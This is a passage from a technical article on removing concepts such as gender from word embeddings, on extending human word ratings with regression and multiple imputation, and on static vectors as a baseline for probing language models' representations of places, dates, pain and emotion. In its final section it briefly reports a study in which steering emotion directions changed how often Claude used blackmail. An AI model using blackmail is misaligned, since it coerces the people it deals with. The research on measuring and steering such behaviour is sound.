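| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters without labels | 99.9% / 92.5% | 100% / 85.6% |
| Classifier fitted on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 others | 98.25% / 88.88% | 98.65% / 96.53% |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and its neighbours' | 0.741 / 0.686 | 0.773 / 0.736 |

A line of algebra explains why so much survives. After the removal, the dot product of two words is

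$$x' \cdot z' = x \cdot z - (x \cdot w)(z \cdot w)$$

If two vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.2 along w, removing it lowers their similarity by only 0.04. "Nurse" no longer lies closer to "she" than to "he", but it still lies close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The high accuracies partly reflect the choice of words, because the most biased words are the easiest to sort. Even so, the direction a regression finds for a property is one way to read it, and other coordinates may carry enough correlated information to reconstruct it.

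In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed gender information from word embeddings in repeated rounds. Each round fits a linear classifier for gender to the current embeddings and removes the direction it used, until linear classifiers fail. After 35 rounds on GloVe, linear accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions reduced it to 54.4%, while removing directions defined by ten hand-picked pairs such as "woman" and "man" left it at 80.7%. But a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

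Removing one well-chosen direction can be enough to stop linear classifiers. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed the direction of the difference between the average vectors of the male and female words. Linear classifiers then did about as badly as they do after the 10 to 15 rounds that the iterative method usually needs, but a nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6%.

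*LEACE* proves that, under a convex loss such as squared error, no linear rule can beat a constant prediction if two classes have the same average vector, but some linear rule can if the averages differ. A linear rule's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class's average vector, and the spread of words around that average can only add to the expected loss. For the mappings to feature norms, equal averages mean that $X^\top y = 0$ for a yes-or-no property, so ridge regression gives every coordinate a weight of zero and PLS finds no first direction. *LEACE* also derives the smallest change to the vectors that makes the averages equal. The guarantee holds for the words used to calculate the averages and only approximately for others.

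Equal averages overall can still leave differences within groups. The invented audit had 100 dangerous things, of which 70% were animals, and 200 harmless things, of which 15% were animals. Suppose that, after the removal, some linear score is on average a points higher for animals than for other things, and b points higher for dangerous things than for harmless things of the same kind. Equal overall averages require

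$$(0.70 - 0.15)\,a + b = 0$$

so b = −0.55a. If the score still separates animals from other things, it must also separate dangerous animals from harmless ones, though with the sign reversed. The only way to avoid this is to lose the animal information as well. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove the general version for any two associated yes-or-no labels. In their experiments with images of faces, attributes remained readable within groups after a *LEACE* removal in all four vision models they tested. Danger and category are associated in the same way, so a removal study of either should also check within groups.

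### From removal to use

Ravfogel and colleagues also applied their method to a classifier that adds up the fastText vectors of the words in a short biography and predicts the person's profession from 28 options. For each profession, they measured the gap between the shares of men's and women's biographies that the classifier got right, then took the root mean square of these gaps across professions. They then removed gender from the input, refitted the classifier and repeated the measurement. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their single direction.

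| Input | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 78.1% | 0.184 |
| After up to 150 learned directions | 73.0% | 0.089 |
| After one difference of averages | 75.6% | 0.092 |

The gap fell by half, which is evidence that the classifier used gender information in its input. Removing a single direction gives better evidence than removing many, because removing many can also damage other information.

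Such damage can also raise a score misleadingly. After the iterative removal, the correlation between GloVe similarities and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489. This rise doesn't show that gender had been distorting the similarities, because Haghighatkhah and colleagues found no such rise after removing their one direction, and got the same improvement when they then removed random directions. A removal study therefore needs a control that removes the same number of random directions.

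A comparable test for BERT's input vectors would remove the difference between animals and other things, then check whether the model's predictions for a missing word change more than they do after a random removal. If the predictions didn't change, the result would be hard to interpret. The later layers are nonlinear, so they could use information that a linear removal leaves behind, and they could also infer from the rest of the sentence that the word is an animal. *LEACE* addresses the second problem by removing a concept at every layer in turn.

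### Extending ratings to new words

Some applications don't depend on what the vectors encode. Psychologists use ratings of words to choose materials for experiments and to predict how people respond to words. *Computational Estimation of Lexical Semantic Norms* (Snefjella and Blank, 2021) reports that English speakers know about 40,000 words, but that most properties have ratings for only 1,000 to 10,000 of them. A mapping fitted on the rated words can estimate ratings for the rest. If these estimates are accurate, they are useful even when the mapping bases them on a word's category.

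A mapping's error should be small compared with the uncertainty in the human ratings. *Augmenting semantic lexicons using word embeddings and transfer learning* (2021) uses word embeddings to extend a list of happiness scores, each the average of 50 people's ratings. The standard deviation of a word's individual ratings is 1.38 on average, so the average of 50 ratings has a standard error of about 0.2. A mapping with a typical error of 1 point would be about as close to the average as a single person's rating, but much less precise than the published scores.

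In *Semantic Norm Extrapolation is a Missing Data Problem* (2020), Bryor Snefjella and Idan Blank warned that treating estimated ratings as if people had provided them should lead to biased results and too many false positives. Estimated ratings vary less than real ones because a regression leaves out whatever it can't predict, and later analyses don't account for how uncertain each estimate was. The risk is greatest when an analysis tests whether the effect of one property depends on another.

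Snefjella and Blank give an example about how quickly people recognise a string of letters as a word. Theory predicted that usefulness speeds up responses to words for harmless things but slows down responses to words for dangerous things. This pattern reversed and was not significant when they filled in missing ratings of danger and usefulness with ordinary predictions. It was weaker than predicted, and also not significant, when they used only words with human ratings. It appeared as predicted when they used multiple imputation, which fills in each missing value several times.

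Category shortcuts may partly explain the reversal. The analysis depends on words for things that are both dangerous and useful, such as "knife". A mapping that gives every kitchen tool a low danger rating makes these words look ordinary.

In multiple imputation, each missing rating gets M different values, drawn at random from those that are plausible given all the other data, including the response times. The researcher analyses each completed dataset separately and averages the results. The variance of the final estimate is

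$$T = \bar W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)B$$

where $\bar W$ is the average variance within the M analyses and B is the variance between their results. If the vectors predict a property badly, the imputed values differ a lot between the datasets. B is then large, and the final result is suitably uncertain.

Snefjella and Blank found that words without ratings are not a random sample of the vocabulary, so dropping them can also bias the results. They conclude that extending ratings to these words should be standard practice, provided researchers use multiple imputation. Researchers have also begun to get missing ratings from large language models, and *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) is a guide to doing so. Those ratings are also estimates, so they raise the same statistical problem.

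### A baseline for claims about language models

The other sound use of a mapping is as a baseline for probes that read properties from a language model's activations. Static vectors contain only word associations, with no processing of the sentence. If they support the same predictions as the activations, the probe's success isn't enough to conclude that the model has built a representation of the world beyond word associations.

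In Barenholtz's tests on place names and historical figures, language models sorted names into countries and centuries much better than GloVe or word2vec. Part of their advantage could come from identifying whom or what a name refers to. Averaging the vectors for the words in a name gives two people called John Smith the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. The table gives R² and the median error for only the names that have such a vector.

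| Input | R², latitude / longitude | Error, km | R², year of death | Error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words of the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words of the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

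The article vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates and come close to Llama-2 on dates. Pythia's median error on coordinates is half theirs, though. The R² values are probably the same because Pythia places most names fairly well but a few very far from their true locations, and R² penalises large errors heavily.

The comparison also favours the article vectors in two ways. Someone has already matched each name to the right article, a step that the language models have to do themselves, and the names in the dataset come from Wikipedia, as the articles do. Barenholtz therefore presents the result as proof that word associations can support such predictions, not as a fair contest with the language models.

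Two further results show how much static embeddings share with language models' activations. Averaging the models' own input vectors over the tokens in a name gives an R² of 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as static embeddings, so the rest of the models' accuracy comes from later processing. Barenholtz also removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function of the static vectors could predict. This was at most a third of the activations' variance, but R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions had almost no effect.

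### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same baseline to claims about inner states. Valen Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) had reported a "pain axis" in 25 language models. Their main test uses 200 short first-person sentences, half about some kind of pain and half about other things, such as fear, bad news or harmless sensations. The axis is the difference between the two halves' average activations, after removing the main directions along which the non-painful sentences vary. Barenholtz instead calculated the axis from the average of each sentence's static word vectors. The scores are AUROCs on held-out sentences.

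| Input | Main sentences | More formulaic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords and other surface features | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Word2vec | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| FastText | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 |

Results from static vectors show that an independent review went too far when it concluded, from tests of surface features, that the language models' success was not due to vocabulary. Static vectors match "slices" with "stab" even if only one of them occurs in the training sentences, which a keyword count can't do. With static vectors, injuries described as painless also scored much lower than painful ones, as they did with the language models.

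The language models still do better. For example, every language model separated pain from intense positive experiences, but static vectors did so only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71. The static axis may therefore respond partly to intensity.

For emotions, the original claim came from Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to find directions for each emotion rather than its name, so they had the model write stories in which a character feels the emotion, without naming it or using a direct synonym. They didn't release the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same instructions and a different model. On topics not used for fitting, static vectors separated each emotion from the others with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Choosing among the 12 emotions with these vectors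 gave the right answer for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for guessing.

The static vector for the emotion's name, without any stories, reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. Banning a word evidently leaves in place the words that usually accompany it. The same was true of comments people wrote on Reddit, where leaving out every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01. However, we can't tell how far Claude exceeds the baseline without its scores on the same stories.

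### Where the baseline stops

A good score from static vectors doesn't show that a language model lacks a richer representation, because two systems can make the same predictions in different ways. When a language model scores higher, its lead could come from better word associations or from something different in kind. Barenholtz suggests reporting the size of the lead and what it consists of, such as finer sorting into countries or a better order within them. The largest language model in these comparisons on places and dates was Llama-2-7B, which is small by current standards, so larger models may do more.

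Averaged word vectors also ignore word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. Replacing one number in a 200-word story moves the average by only a two-hundredth of the difference between the two numbers' vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues used scenarios in which one quantity changes and the wording stays almost the same. If a model's emotion directions respond to the quantity in the right way, averaged static vectors can't explain the response.

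The static-vector baseline also has no bearing on how a model behaves. Tagliabue and colleagues added their pain direction to the activations of language models, which then wrote about being worthless and having failed. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions affected what Claude did, including how often it used blackmail. Static vectors can reproduce the results of reading a direction but not the effects of changing a model's activations along it, so these experiments need their own controls, such as adding random directions of the same size.
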